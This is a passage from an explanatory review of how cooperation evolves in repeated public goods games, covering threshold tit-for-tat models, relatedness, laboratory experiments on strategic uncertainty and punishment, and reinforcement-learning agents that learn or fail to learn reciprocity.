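| 100 | 98% | 94% |

With r/n fixed, strict tit-for-tat can sustain full contribution among less patient players as groups get larger, but full contribution is still harder to reach. In a group of 100, the higher returns cannot make up for how rarely a conditional contributor is grouped with 99 others.

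Tit-for-tat can spread from a smaller share of the population if its threshold is lenient. In the four-player game with r = 1.6 and an average of 100 rounds, threshold tit-for-tat with k = 2 starts to spread at a share of 11 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the strict version. But it stops growing at 48 per cent, because a player is then often grouped with three others who use it, and that player could defect without causing them to stop cooperating.

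In a group of ten, the most lenient threshold at which contributors still make a profit is k = 6. The strategy with this threshold cannot spread from any starting share unless the game lasts more than about 12,000 rounds on average. Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarize Boyd and Richerson's result as showing that natural selection is unlikely to favor cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are very closely related.

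Part of this difficulty comes from the threshold, since one missing contributor can end all cooperation. In *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, Takezawa and Price (2010) studied players who can contribute any amount and adjust it continuously. In a talk with the same title, Takezawa called Boyd and Richerson's conclusion premature and reported that the results change significantly when players respond gradually to the others' average contribution.

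### How much relatedness helps

Rare contributors do better if they tend to end up in the same groups. Biologists measure this tendency with *relatedness*. When a strategy is rare, relatedness is roughly the chance that another member of a user's group has inherited the same strategy.

Boyd and Richerson's model assumed that each of the other group members shared an individual's strategy independently, with a chance that depended on relatedness. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, point out that if two members share a gene through common descent, a third is more likely to share it too. In a band of ten people with a relatedness of 7 per cent, the independence assumption gives a member with a rare strategy a chance of about 1 in 3.8 million that at least seven of the other nine use it as well. Accounting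 for the clustering of shared genes raises that chance to about 1 in 5,300. The earlier model therefore overestimated how closely related people must be for conditional cooperation to spread.

Even with clustering, strict strategies have great difficulty spreading when rare. The next table applies Boyd and colleagues' formulas to groups of ten with r = 4. It shows how many rounds a game must last, on average, for a rare threshold strategy to spread.

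| Contributors needed to continue, including the player | Relatedness 7% | Relatedness 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7 rounds | 400 rounds |
| 8 of 10 | 800 rounds | 200 million rounds |

The two levels of relatedness are close to published genetic estimates for present-day foragers, which differ by a factor of seven. Whether the lenient strategy could have spread among early humans by this route therefore depends heavily on which estimate is more accurate. At r = 2 it could not spread at all, because three contributors in a group of ten contribute more than they get back. In bands of 40, a strategy that requires ten contributors can invade under plausible conditions only if relatedness is near the higher estimate, and one that requires 32 needs an enormous number of rounds even at that level.

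When lenient strategies do invade, the population usually settles at a stable mixture in which most people defect, so contribution does not become widespread.

Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, derive an approximation that makes the role of the threshold clear. Let θ be the share of members who must contribute for cooperation to continue, and R the relatedness. If groups have a fixed size, a rare conditional strategy spreads when the number of rounds exceeds

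(loss/gain) · [(1 − θ)^(−(1/R − 1)) − 1].

Here "loss" is what a lone contributor loses in a round, and "gain" is what each contributor earns per round when the group is exactly at the threshold. If the two are equal and relatedness is 7 per cent, the strategy needs about 18 rounds at a threshold of 20 per cent, 45 rounds at 25 per cent and 10,000 rounds at 50 per cent.

In the public goods game, contributors profit only if their share of the group is above 1/r. At r = 1.6, the threshold must therefore be at least 62.5 per cent. With a threshold of 65 per cent and a relatedness of 10 per cent, the formula gives more than 300,000 rounds for cooperation to spread. Strategies with low thresholds spread easily, but they are viable only when r is high.

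Schonmann and Boyd conclude that widespread human cooperation more likely evolved through punishment that depends on how many others punish. A few punishers can make a whole group contribute, so such a strategy can have a low threshold and still produce near-universal contribution.

### How one strategy prepares the way for another

A strategy that cannot invade a population of defectors may still invade once that population has changed. Hilbe and colleagues studied this with five strategies: always defect, always contribute, proportional tit-for-tat, an extortionate strategy and a generous one. The last two had a slope of 0.8, compared with 1 for proportional tit-for-tat. The simulated population started as 100 defectors and played an infinitely repeated game with r = 2.

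Cooperation never spread in groups of four when the only players were defectors and generous players. A generous player among three defectors contributes in 22 per cent of rounds and loses 0.11 per round on average, while each defector gains 0.11.

Adding proportional tit-for-tat changed the outcome. Among defectors, a player who uses it soon stops contributing, and the early losses do not affect the average payoff of an infinitely repeated game. The strategy therefore earns the same as always defecting and can become common by neutral drift. Generous players then have partners who reciprocate their contributions. Four players who all use proportional tit-for-tat and occasionally make mistakes contribute half the time and earn 0.5 each. If one of them switches to the generous strategy, the group moves to full contribution and everyone earns 1.

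Proportional tit-for-tat therefore helps generosity spread but does not remain dominant itself. Extortionate strategies can have the same effect because they also stop contributing among defectors. When all five strategies were available, generous populations did not last indefinitely. Unconditional contributors earn as much as generous players in a cooperative population, so they spread by random drift, and defectors then returned to exploit them.

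The cycle broke down in larger groups. Generous players were the most common type in groups of fewer than six, but in groups of eight the population settled on defectors or extortioners. The turning point was six because the researchers chose a slope of 0.8. The lowest slope at which a generous strategy still deters defectors rises with group size and reaches 0.8 at n = 6. With a slope of 0.9, the turning point would have been 11. The decline of generous players in larger groups is therefore a more general finding than the turning point of six.

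Hilbe and colleagues ran a second set of simulations to check that the decline did not depend on the five strategies. In these, new players could use any strategy based on the last round, and r was 2.4. Average payoffs were close to the maximum of 1.4 in small groups and fell sharply in larger ones. The time needed to compute payoffs for arbitrary strategies grows exponentially with group size, which makes such simulations impractical beyond about ten players.

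The same researchers also studied how one player with a fixed strategy fares while the rest of the group adapts. In small groups, a player who always used proportional tit-for-tat tended to draw the others towards cooperative strategies and did better than with any of the other four strategies. In groups of eight, the others ended up with much the same mix of strategies whichever one that player used, except that they favored always defecting when the player always contributed.

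Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators in the multiplayer iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a similar limit with strategies based on behavior in experiments. Their conditional contributors respond to what the others do but are also more likely to contribute if they themselves contributed in the last round. In groups of up to four, these players can coexist with unconditional contributors and defectors. The researchers found no mixture of all three in groups of five and proved that none exists when groups become very large.

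### Longer memories and the all-or-none strategy

Players who remember more rounds have more ways to respond to a rare defection. In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) studied infinitely repeated public goods games with any number of players, who can count contributions over any fixed number of past rounds. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen strategy that sustains full contribution can resist every invader that does not sustain it.

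Longer memory raises this probability, especially in small groups. Adding players lowers it because each player's punishment has less effect. When Stewart and Plotkin let memory evolve, populations tended to move from short memories and defection to long memories and cooperation. This often happened even when remembering more directly reduced a player's payoff.

The all-or-none strategy, which requires memory of only one round, holds up better than generosity in larger groups. In the second set of simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, populations spent more than 20 per cent of the time close to it when groups had fewer than five members, and 12 per cent with seven members, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. In *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) found that the strategy remains successful as groups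 grow if r/n stays constant. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that this condition applies to many real cases, such as the management of shared resources.

The all-or-none strategy also has trouble starting. A lone user among defectors contributes in every second round, after each round in which nobody did, and never gets anyone to join in. In an endless game with random groups and only these two strategies, all-or-none players gain on defectors once

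pⁿ⁻¹ > (1 − r/n)/(r − 1).

With r/n fixed at 0.4, reciprocators need to make up 84 per cent of the population in groups of ten and 96 per cent in groups of 100. If only a few players use the strategy at first, it can therefore become common only by chance or after other strategies displace the defectors.

### When mistakes help

Mistakes end cooperation under many conditional strategies, but they can protect those strategies from invaders. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game*, which covers groups of any size, argues that mistakes can make both strict and lenient threshold strategies evolutionarily stable.

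When players make no mistakes, unconditional contributors earn as much as players who use strict tit-for-tat, because nobody defects. Their numbers can therefore grow by drift until defectors have someone to exploit. When players do make mistakes, cooperation sometimes breaks down, and unconditional contributors keep contributing after everyone else has stopped, so they earn less and do not accumulate.

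Lenient strategies benefit in another way. Suppose four players use threshold tit-for-tat with k = 2 and r = 1.6, and each move has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong. The group tolerates one mistake at a time. If Ann always defects, she uses up that tolerance, and the first mistake by Ben, Carla or Dev makes the rest of the group stop contributing. She earns about 1.2 per round until then, which is 34 rounds on average. Without mistakes she could defect for ever, but with them she would do better to use the same strategy as the others if the game lasts more than about 36 rounds on average.

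Such protection matters only after a strategy has become common. *Reciprocity*, a review of research on reciprocal behavior in humans and other animals, cites a result by Bowles and Gintis that reciprocity is unlikely to evolve in groups of four if players make mistakes only 2 per cent of the time. Mistakes can have this effect by raising the barrier calculated earlier. If players make no mistakes in a four-player game that lasts 100 rounds on average, strict tit-for-tat needs a share of 22 per cent to start spreading. With a 2 per cent error rate, full contribution lasts only about 13 rounds and the share needed rises to around 45 per cent.

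### Reputation outside the pool

Group members often deal with each other in pairs as well, so they can punish a known defector by refusing to do them favors instead of withholding contributions from everyone. This harms only the defector, and the person who refuses keeps what they would have spent on the favor. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) modelled this in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, where people who fail to contribute are no longer entitled to help from others.

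The threat of withholding favors from defectors also works in large groups if everyone knows who defected, because the gain from defecting in a round never exceeds one contribution. In the four-player game with r = 1.6, permanent defection is unprofitable if the defector loses favors worth more than 0.6 per round.

Hilbe and colleagues list pairwise incentives, alliances and central institutions among the mechanisms that may explain cooperation in large human groups. They add that all of these are costly, so their own origin needs an evolutionary explanation.

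Wei and colleagues (2025) bring reputation into the group game itself in *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*. A player who contributes less because the group has a bad reputation also hurts its well-behaved members, a drawback that refusing personal favors does not have.

### How much depends on the modeller's choices

Whether cooperation evolves in these models depends on more than the number of players in a group. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated only two-player games. In populations of 100 with rare new strategies, many prisoner's dilemmas remained at low payoffs. In populations of 1,000, where each player switched to a random strategy 1 per cent of the time, strategies based on the last round reached the maximum payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas he tested.

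Cooperation prevailed even in the most extreme case, where cooperating cost 99.7 per cent of the benefit it gave the other player. This corresponds to a multiplication factor of about 1.0015 in the two-player public goods game.

Nowak attributes the effect to variety among strategies. When switching is frequent, new strategies that resemble tit-for-tat appear more often and shorten periods of defection. In a large population, a variety of conditional strategies also slows the drift towards unconditional contributors, which keeps defectors from returning. But switching too frequently overwhelms the effect of copying.

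The result also depends on how the simulation generates random strategies. In most of these simulations, new strategies often contributed or defected with near certainty after a given outcome. When Nowak drew all probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, the population reached high payoffs in far fewer games.

In the simulations that allowed any strategy based on the last round, Hilbe and colleagues used 100 players, rare switching and evenly drawn probabilities. Nowak found that even pairs often fail to cooperate under these conditions, so some of the decline that Hilbe and colleagues observed in larger groups may come from the settings. Even in a larger and more varied population, a generous strategy with too low a slope would lose to defectors at any group size, and strict strategies would need many members of the same group to play similarly.

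Models based on relatedness also require cooperative groups to be able to grow or send out more migrants than others. If crowding limits reproduction within a group, contributors compete with the relatives they have helped. Schonmann and Boyd simulated two populations with the same payoffs, a threshold of 20 per cent and a relatedness of about 11 per cent. Conditional contributors could invade if the game lasted about 8 rounds when crowding had a weak effect, but they needed about 230 rounds when the effect was five times as strong.

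## Laboratory experiments with people

In the evolutionary models, strict reciprocity spreads only if enough of the population already uses it. A person deciding whether to contribute makes a similar calculation, based on how likely they think the others are to reciprocate. Economists call uncertainty about what the other players will do *strategic uncertainty*. It helps explain why real groups often fail to cooperate even when full contribution is an equilibrium.

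### How sure a player needs to be

Suppose Ann thinks that each of the other players uses the grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Joining in then pays under the same condition that strict tit-for-tat must meet to spread among defectors, with p now standing for her belief instead of a share of the population:

pⁿ⁻¹ ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − r/n)/(δ(r − 1)).

At r = 1.6 and δ = 0.9, p must again be at least 0.04 with two players, 0.48 with four and 0.81 with ten, although full contribution is an equilibrium in all three cases.

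The formula assumes that the others choose independently. If Ann expects them all to do the same thing, a probability of 0.11 is enough with four players and 0.16 with ten. Group size matters much less under this belief than under independence, so an experiment can test which belief fits people's behavior better.

### Groups of two, four and ten

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 252 students. Each student played 20 repeated games, with new partners in each game and a 75 per cent chance of another round after every round.

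A player earned $20 in a round if everyone contributed and $11 if nobody did. Contributing cost either $9 or $1, depending on the version of the game. Unlike in a public goods game, a single defector deprived all the others of the whole benefit. After each round, players learned only whether all the others had contributed.

The cost of contributing did not change with group size, so the condition for the grim trigger to be an equilibrium did not change either. δ had to be at least 0.5 when contributing cost $9 and at least 0.1 when it cost $1, and it was high enough in every version. The probability p that a player needed did change with group size. The researchers chose the costs so that a player needed the same p in a group of two at $9 as in a group of four at $1, and the same p in a group of four at $9 as in a group of ten at $1.

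| Players | Cost | p needed | Contributed in round 1 | Contributed in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79% | 41% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 36% | 19% |

These rates come from the last five games, when the students were experienced. At a cost of $9, going from two players to four almost eliminated contributions. All four members contributed in only one of the 1,145 rounds that groups of four played at that cost.

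The formula with independent beliefs predicts later rounds fairly well. The two versions that needed p = 0.33 had similar contribution rates, well above those in the other two. Earlier two-player experiments with the same values of p suggested rates of about 37 and 16 per cent, and only the groups of four at $9 were far from these figures. If players had expected the others all to act alike, group size would have made no difference at a given cost.

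First-round choices fit less well. Players were much more willing to try contributing when it cost $1 than when it cost $9, even when they needed the same p. In groups of ten, 36 per cent of players contributed in the first round, far too few for a whole group to succeed.

Some groups changed size after ten games. When pairs became groups of four, players kept contributing at first, but by the last game only 17 per cent contributed in the first round. When groups of four became pairs, first-round contributions jumped from 18 to 60 per cent and stayed near that level. Players tried cooperating again in pairs even though they had seen cooperation fail repeatedly in the larger groups.

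Talking should help if players defect because they doubt the others. Boczoń and colleagues let groups of four at $9 exchange messages before each of the last ten games. Nearly everyone then contributed in the first round, and about 80 per cent of later choices were contributions. Messages helped much less when the researchers lowered δ to 0.5, where keeping a promise to contribute was no longer clearly worthwhile. The grim trigger is only just an equilibrium at that value, so the slightest doubt about another player is enough to make defecting better. Contributions made up 30 per cent of choices in the first round but only 4 per cent in later rounds.

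In a final version, the group needed only two contributors out of four. The players had to work out who would contribute and who would benefit for free, the same conflict that arises under threshold tit-for-tat. If Ann expects too few others to contribute, her contribution would be wasted, and if she expects enough without her, it is unnecessary. At a cost of $9, no single value of p makes it worthwhile for her to contribute. These groups succeeded in 26 per cent of rounds, compared with 36 per cent for pairs in which both players had to contribute. Groups that needed all four contributors never succeeded in the games compared.

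### Group size when the equilibrium condition stays the same

Martínez-Martínez and Normann used a game closer to the public goods game, in which each additional contributor raises everyone's payoff. Their basic version is equivalent to a public goods game with r = 1.33 for two players, 1.6 for four and 1.8 for nine. The threshold for δ is 0.5 at every group size.

About 70 students in Düsseldorf played 21 games each, in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They could switch between contributing and defecting at any moment instead of playing in rounds, and they saw what share of the group was contributing. A game lasted a minute on average but could end at any time.

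Averaged over all versions of the game, players contributed 57 per cent of the time in pairs and 13 per cent in groups of nine, with a steady decline in between. Only pairs and groups of three regularly achieved full contribution. They also learned to contribute more over the session, while larger groups did not. In groups of three, the contribution rate was 45 percentage points higher in the last seven games than in the first seven.

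The equilibrium condition cannot explain this decline, because it was the same for every group size. Strategic uncertainty can explain the direction of the decline, but it explains the extent less well. If players can react within a tenth of a second, the shortest interval that the software recorded, the p they need rises from 0.002 in pairs to 0.45 in groups of nine. Someone who thought that each of the others was as likely to use the grim trigger as to defect should therefore have contributed even in the largest groups. People react more slowly than that, and a slower reaction gives a defector more time to profit. With a delay of five seconds, the required p is 0.09 for pairs and 0.74 for groups of nine, which fits the results better.

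In another version of the game, the researchers lowered the payoff for contributing alone from 6 to 2, while everyone still earned 14 if all contributed and 10 if all defected. This change doesn't affect the threshold for δ, which depends only on what a player gains by defecting when everyone else contributes. But it makes contributing riskier for a player who is unsure whether the others will contribute, and the contribution rate fell by about 9 percentage points.

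In further sessions, players could contribute any fraction of the full amount. They contributed much less than when they had to choose between everything and nothing, even though a cautious player could now contribute a little and increase the amount if others followed. According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann, too few players were willing to go first in raising their contributions. The equilibrium condition does not explain this difference either, because in the basic version the threshold for δ is 0.5 whatever amount the players settle on.

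### Random and known endings

By backward induction, selfish players who know which round is last should never contribute. If the game ends at a random round, they may contribute in every round.

Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, compared fixed and random endings in groups of four. Each of 180 students received five tokens per round and could keep them or contribute them, with r = 2. Some groups knew they would play six rounds, and others knew they would play 11. For the rest, a die throw after each round gave a five-in-six chance of continuing, so those games lasted six rounds on average. With these numbers, the grim trigger is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.33, and a player needs a p of 0.46 to join in.

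The table shows the average number of tokens contributed.

| Round | Known end after 6 | Known end after 11 | Random end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 9 | – | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 11 | – | 0.5 | 2.7 |

Contributions started at about half the tokens in all three versions and did not differ significantly between versions in the first five rounds. After that, they fell as the end approached in games with a known ending, but did not fall in games with a random ending. Only three groups with a random ending reached round 11, but the groups that played longer had not contributed more in the early rounds. Over all rounds, players contributed an average of 2.7 tokens with a random ending and 2.1 with a known one.

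Two earlier studies found a similar difference near the end but not overall. In *An Experimental Study of Finitely and Infinitely Repeated Linear Public Goods Games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017), people played 15 games in groups of two or four. The games lasted either exactly five rounds or a random number averaging five. As players gained experience, contributions in the last round fell much more sharply when they knew it was the last. The kind of ending had no consistent effect on average contributions, though in groups of four, which most resemble those of Anderson and colleagues, the average was higher with a random ending. Tan and Wei (2014) compared games of exactly ten rounds with games of random length averaging ten, in groups of five. Contributions again fell steeply at the end when players knew the length, but did not differ significantly over the whole game.

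As the theory predicts, contributions collapse when players can no longer influence later rounds. Contrary to the theory, players do contribute in early rounds even when they know when the game will end. When the ending is random, contributions of about half the tokens are consistent with the theory, but so is almost any other level.

It is also unclear whether players in games with a random ending used threats at all. If they did, they should have contributed less after others cut their contributions. Anderson and colleagues found a clear relationship like this in the games with a known ending, but no significant one in the games with a random ending, where the theory predicts it. This may be partly because each group played only one game, so its members had little chance to learn what would follow a defection.

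### How many people contribute conditionally

In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr had 44 participants fill in a table stating in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. The answers determined real payments. Half of the participants would contribute more if the others did, and just under a third would contribute nothing regardless of what the others contributed.

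Many researchers have since repeated the exercise. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a meta-analysis by Thöni and Volk in which 61 per cent of participants were conditional cooperators and 19 per cent never contributed. Another 10 per cent contributed more as the others' average contribution rose to a certain level, then less as it rose further.

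The table applies to a single round, so contributing cannot prevent retaliation or earn anything later. Someone who only wanted money would enter zero everywhere. Most people are thus willing to match others' contributions at a cost to themselves. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat do not require this willingness.

### Why contributions decline anyway

In experiments of fixed length, contributions usually start at around half of what players have and fall to very little by the end. A few people who never contribute can cause this decline even if everyone else matches the average contribution of the other players, just as a single defector gradually lowers contributions in a group that uses proportional tit-for-tat.

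Contributions can also decline when everyone reciprocates. If every player contributes only 80 per cent of the others' average in the previous round, contributions drop to a third of their initial level after five rounds.

In 1988, James Andreoni discovered the *restart effect*, in which contributions jump back up if the experimenter announces at the end that the same group will play again. Players who had only been matching each other's falling contributions, or had gradually learned that defecting pays, would have no reason to contribute more after the announcement, so neither process explains the effect.

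Ambrus and Pathak (2010), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, explain both the decline and the restart with a model of selfish and reciprocal players who know each other's types. Selfish players contribute early in the game because reciprocal players will respond by contributing more later. As the end approaches, fewer rounds remain to benefit from this response, so selfish players stop contributing. Reciprocal players expect this, so they reduce their own contributions.

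Suppose a selfish player in a group of four can contribute 1 per round, with r = 1.6 and ten rounds to play. Each contribution costs 0.6 after the player's own share of the return. If it leads the others to contribute 0.4 more in total in every later round, the player gets back 0.16 per round. Contributing is profitable as long as at least four rounds follow, so up to round 6. If the experimenter then announces ten more rounds, contributing becomes profitable again.

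Ambrus and Pathak's model works even if everyone knows who is selfish, unlike explanations in which selfish players pretend to be reciprocal. But reciprocal players must respond even to someone they know to be selfish. To get a single equilibrium with declining contributions, Ambrus and Pathak also make assumptions about how reciprocity works that they call strong.

Laboratory experiments tested parts of the model with groups of four people, a multiplication factor of r = 1.6 and 20 tokens per player in each round. After every ten rounds, a group had a 25 per cent chance of staying together for another ten. In one session, experienced players contributed nothing in the last round before a restart and 10.9 tokens on average in the first round after it.

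Before a restart, players in another session predicted that the others would contribute an average of 10.9 tokens in the first round, 7.1 in the fifth and 2.2 in the tenth. The actual averages were 10.4, 4.8 and 1.6. Eleven of the 16 players predicted that nobody else would contribute in the last round, yet these 11 contributed more than half of their tokens on average in the first. Confusion about the game or excessive optimism therefore cannot fully explain their contributions.

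Whether a purely selfish player would have profited from contributing is less certain. In restarted groups, an extra token in the first round led the other three players to contribute a total of about 0.73 more tokens in the second. That returned 0.29 tokens to the player, who had given up 0.6 by contributing. The player would have profited only if the extra token also raised contributions enough in later rounds, and Ambrus and Pathak could not reliably estimate that effect.

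The last test examined when players stop contributing. Participants first played a separate game in which they could return a gift. The researchers classified those who returned the least as selfish and those who returned the most as reciprocal, and showed group members each other's records. Selfish players made their last contribution in round 5.2 on average and reciprocal players in round 7.4, as the model predicts. Groups with three reciprocal members contributed 9.8 tokens per player, twice as much as groups with three selfish members.

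### What people's moves suggest about their strategies

Hausladen and colleagues studied how people behave over many rounds, which the answers people give in advance do not reveal. They used 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games of 7 to 30 rounds. They grouped players whose contributions followed a similar pattern, even if the changes came in different rounds. They then fitted a model in which each player intends either to cooperate or to defect in each round and can switch between the two.

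Players in ten-round games showed six patterns of behaviour. Some defected throughout and others contributed throughout, including a group that did so even when the rest contributed little. Another group reduced its contributions gradually, mostly towards the end.

Some players behaved as if they were using a grim trigger. They contributed nearly everything at first, then abruptly stopped and did not resume. Because the change could come in any round, they were probably not planning to defect just before the end. This doesn't prove they were using a grim trigger, though, since a player who became discouraged would show the same pattern of contributions as one who had intended from the start to punish the first defection.

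The most novel finding is a group that Hausladen and colleagues call Switchers, who made up 21 per cent of all players. They alternated between contributing and defecting, often from one round to the next, and responded only weakly to what the others did. Previous studies had mostly treated such players as confused or left them unclassified.

If one player in five is a Switcher, a player in a randomly chosen group of four has about an even chance of meeting at least one among the other three. In a group of ten, the chance is 87 per cent. If a group includes a Switcher, a grim trigger would end cooperation almost immediately, although the Switcher might have contributed again in the next round. Hausladen and colleagues therefore suggest responding patiently to defections.

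That advice depends on whether Switchers are choosing at random. In the model, they have roughly a 50 per cent chance of changing intention in each round, as would be expected of someone who was. Patience would not make a random player more cooperative, though it would preserve cooperation among the other players. Switchers were also rarer in longer games, falling from 41 per cent of players in seven-round games to none in 30-round games. The six patterns leave about 70 per cent of the variation between players unexplained, so they are better understood as rough types than as exact strategies.

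### Fines and rewards for individual players

In most of these experiments, players could respond to a defector only by contributing less, which also hurt everyone else. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players fine individual members of their group. Groups of four played ten rounds with fines and ten without. When the same members stayed together, contributions rose to nearly the maximum with fines and declined without them.

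Fining a defector costs the group less than withholding contributions for a round. In the four-player game with r = 1.6 and a contribution cost of 1, Ann gains 0.6 by defecting. Suppose that each unit another player spends on a fine takes three units from her. The others can cancel her gain by spending 0.2 between them, which costs the group 0.8 including Ann's loss. If nobody contributes for one round, the group loses 2.4.

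Selfish players would still prefer to let someone else pay to impose a fine, and in a known last round they would not pay at all. In a second experiment, *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter changed the groups after every round so that no two people met again. Many participants still paid to fine those who contributed little, even though they could not benefit if those people later contributed more. Their willingness to lose money to punish others made the threat of a fine credible.

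In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (2009), Rand, Dreber and colleagues had groups of four play 50 rounds with r = 1.6. After each round, players could spend 4 units to fine another member 12, to reward another member with 12, or to do either, depending on the version. Both fines and rewards kept contributions high, but players earned more when they could give rewards. When both were available, rewards increased contributions and earnings, while fines lowered earnings without further increasing contributions.

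Part of the advantage in earnings comes from the rules, since each reward took 4 units from the giver and gave the recipient 12. Two players who rewarded each other every round would each gain 8 units per round, whatever happened in the public goods game. Rewards therefore added a series of two-player games in which members could use ordinary tit-for-tat and exclude anyone who didn't contribute. Exclusion is the same kind of threat as withholding favors from people with a bad reputation.

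### Letting a program play

People can also choose a strategy before the game and have a program carry it out. This could make some threats more credible. A player using strict tit-for-tat in a group of three or more would sometimes prefer not to follow it after a defection, but a program that its owner cannot change will follow it anyway. The threat deters others only if they know about the program or can infer its strategy from its moves.

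*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studies delegation in a game where a group must collect a target amount over several rounds. If the group fails, its members risk losing the money they kept. Unlike in the standard public goods game, contributing can be in a selfish player's interest even when everyone knows which round is last, because one more contribution may secure the target.

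Groups contributed more and reached the target more often when all members delegated their decisions to programs. The researchers suggest that delegation worked as a commitment, because participants could not give in to temptation and defect halfway through or react to feeling betrayed. The experiment does not show that programs would help as much in a standard public goods game, where a person could just as easily commit to defecting.

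The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with programs. Participants also wrongly expected the programs to contribute less than people would. In a game where contributing is worthwhile only if the others are likely to reciprocate, that mistake could be enough to make people defect.

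## Experiments with learning algorithms

In the delegation experiment, people chose the strategies and programs carried them out. Researchers have also let programs develop their own strategies through *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one and gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought the highest rewards. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation.

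### Why selfish learners tend to defect

In a repeated game, an agent gains from contributing only if it leads others to contribute later. Early in training, agents don't respond to each other in a stable way because they are all still *exploring*, or trying actions at random to find out what they earn. Suppose Ann learns alongside three agents who each contribute in a random half of the rounds, with r = 1.6. Each contribution lowers her payoff by 0.6, after counting her own share of the return, and doesn't affect what the others do next, so she learns to defect whatever happened in the last round. The other three learn the same. Once exploration ends, everyone defects, and an agent that contributes alone still loses 0.6.

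In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) found that agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma reliably learned to cooperate only when cooperating was already the best move in a single round. The agents could see both players' last moves, so they could have learned tit-for-tat, the grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. Games lasted 20 rounds on average and began as if both players had just cooperated. In an evolving population, rare reciprocators can become more common by meeting each other, but two agents that learn only from each other have no such opportunity.

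Learners cooperate if some of the other players already respond consistently. *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) describes learning agents with four neighbours each. The learners defected if none of their neighbours always used tit-for-tat, began to cooperate if one did, and preferred to cooperate in every situation if two or more did.

Selfish learners sometimes cooperate even without such neighbours. Much of the evidence comes from *Q-learning*, in which an agent keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action in each situation, and updates one entry at a time. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, simulated two Q-learners in what is effectively the two-player public goods game. The agents could not remember past moves, so they could not retaliate, yet they went through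 repeated phases of cooperation.

*Learned Collusion* (2023) explains how a phase of cooperation can begin. An agent that tries cooperating while the other defects learns that defecting is better. But if both happen to try cooperating in the same round, both raise their estimates of what cooperating earns, and they may go on cooperating for a long time.

These coincidences are much rarer in larger groups. At r = 1.6, contributors profit only if at least three of four players contribute, or seven of ten. If each player tries contributing in a random 10 per cent of rounds, enough players contribute at once in about one round in 100 with two players, one in 270 with four and one in 110,000 with ten.

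*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners that remember the last round can also reach a stable equilibrium. For some initial estimates of each action's value, they move from always defecting to cooperating after mutual defection, and then to win-stay, lose-shift.

### Building tit-for-tat into a learner

Selfish training seldom produced tit-for-tat, so Lerer and Peysakhovich built it into their agents. They wanted it to work in games where cooperating takes a series of moves. In one such game, Coins, two players move around a small grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

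The agent first learns two policies, one that maximises the players' total reward and one that maximises its own. It starts by playing the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates how the game would continue with and without the departure to estimate how much the partner gained. Once the sum of these gains passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained, and then returns to cooperating.

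The table shows average scores in Coins.

| Agent | Playing a copy of itself | Playing a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent | 63 | −14 |

The grim trigger did badly against a copy of itself because it treated any unexpected move as a defection, even a harmless one. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent avoided this mistake by measuring what its partner gained. When they trained a new selfish learner against this agent, the learner found that cooperating earned it a higher reward.

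### Whom to answer in a group

In a two-player game, each agent has only one partner to respond to. Researchers who extended the idea to larger groups had to decide which players' behaviour each agent should respond to.

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained five agents in Cleanup, a public goods game in which players collect apples that grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river. One agent, the innovator, was rewarded only for the apples it collected. The other four, the imitators, received an extra reward for matching the innovator's recent level of cooperation. In one version, the imitators measured cooperation by counting how often the innovator had cleaned the river. In another, they learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions increased their own future rewards.

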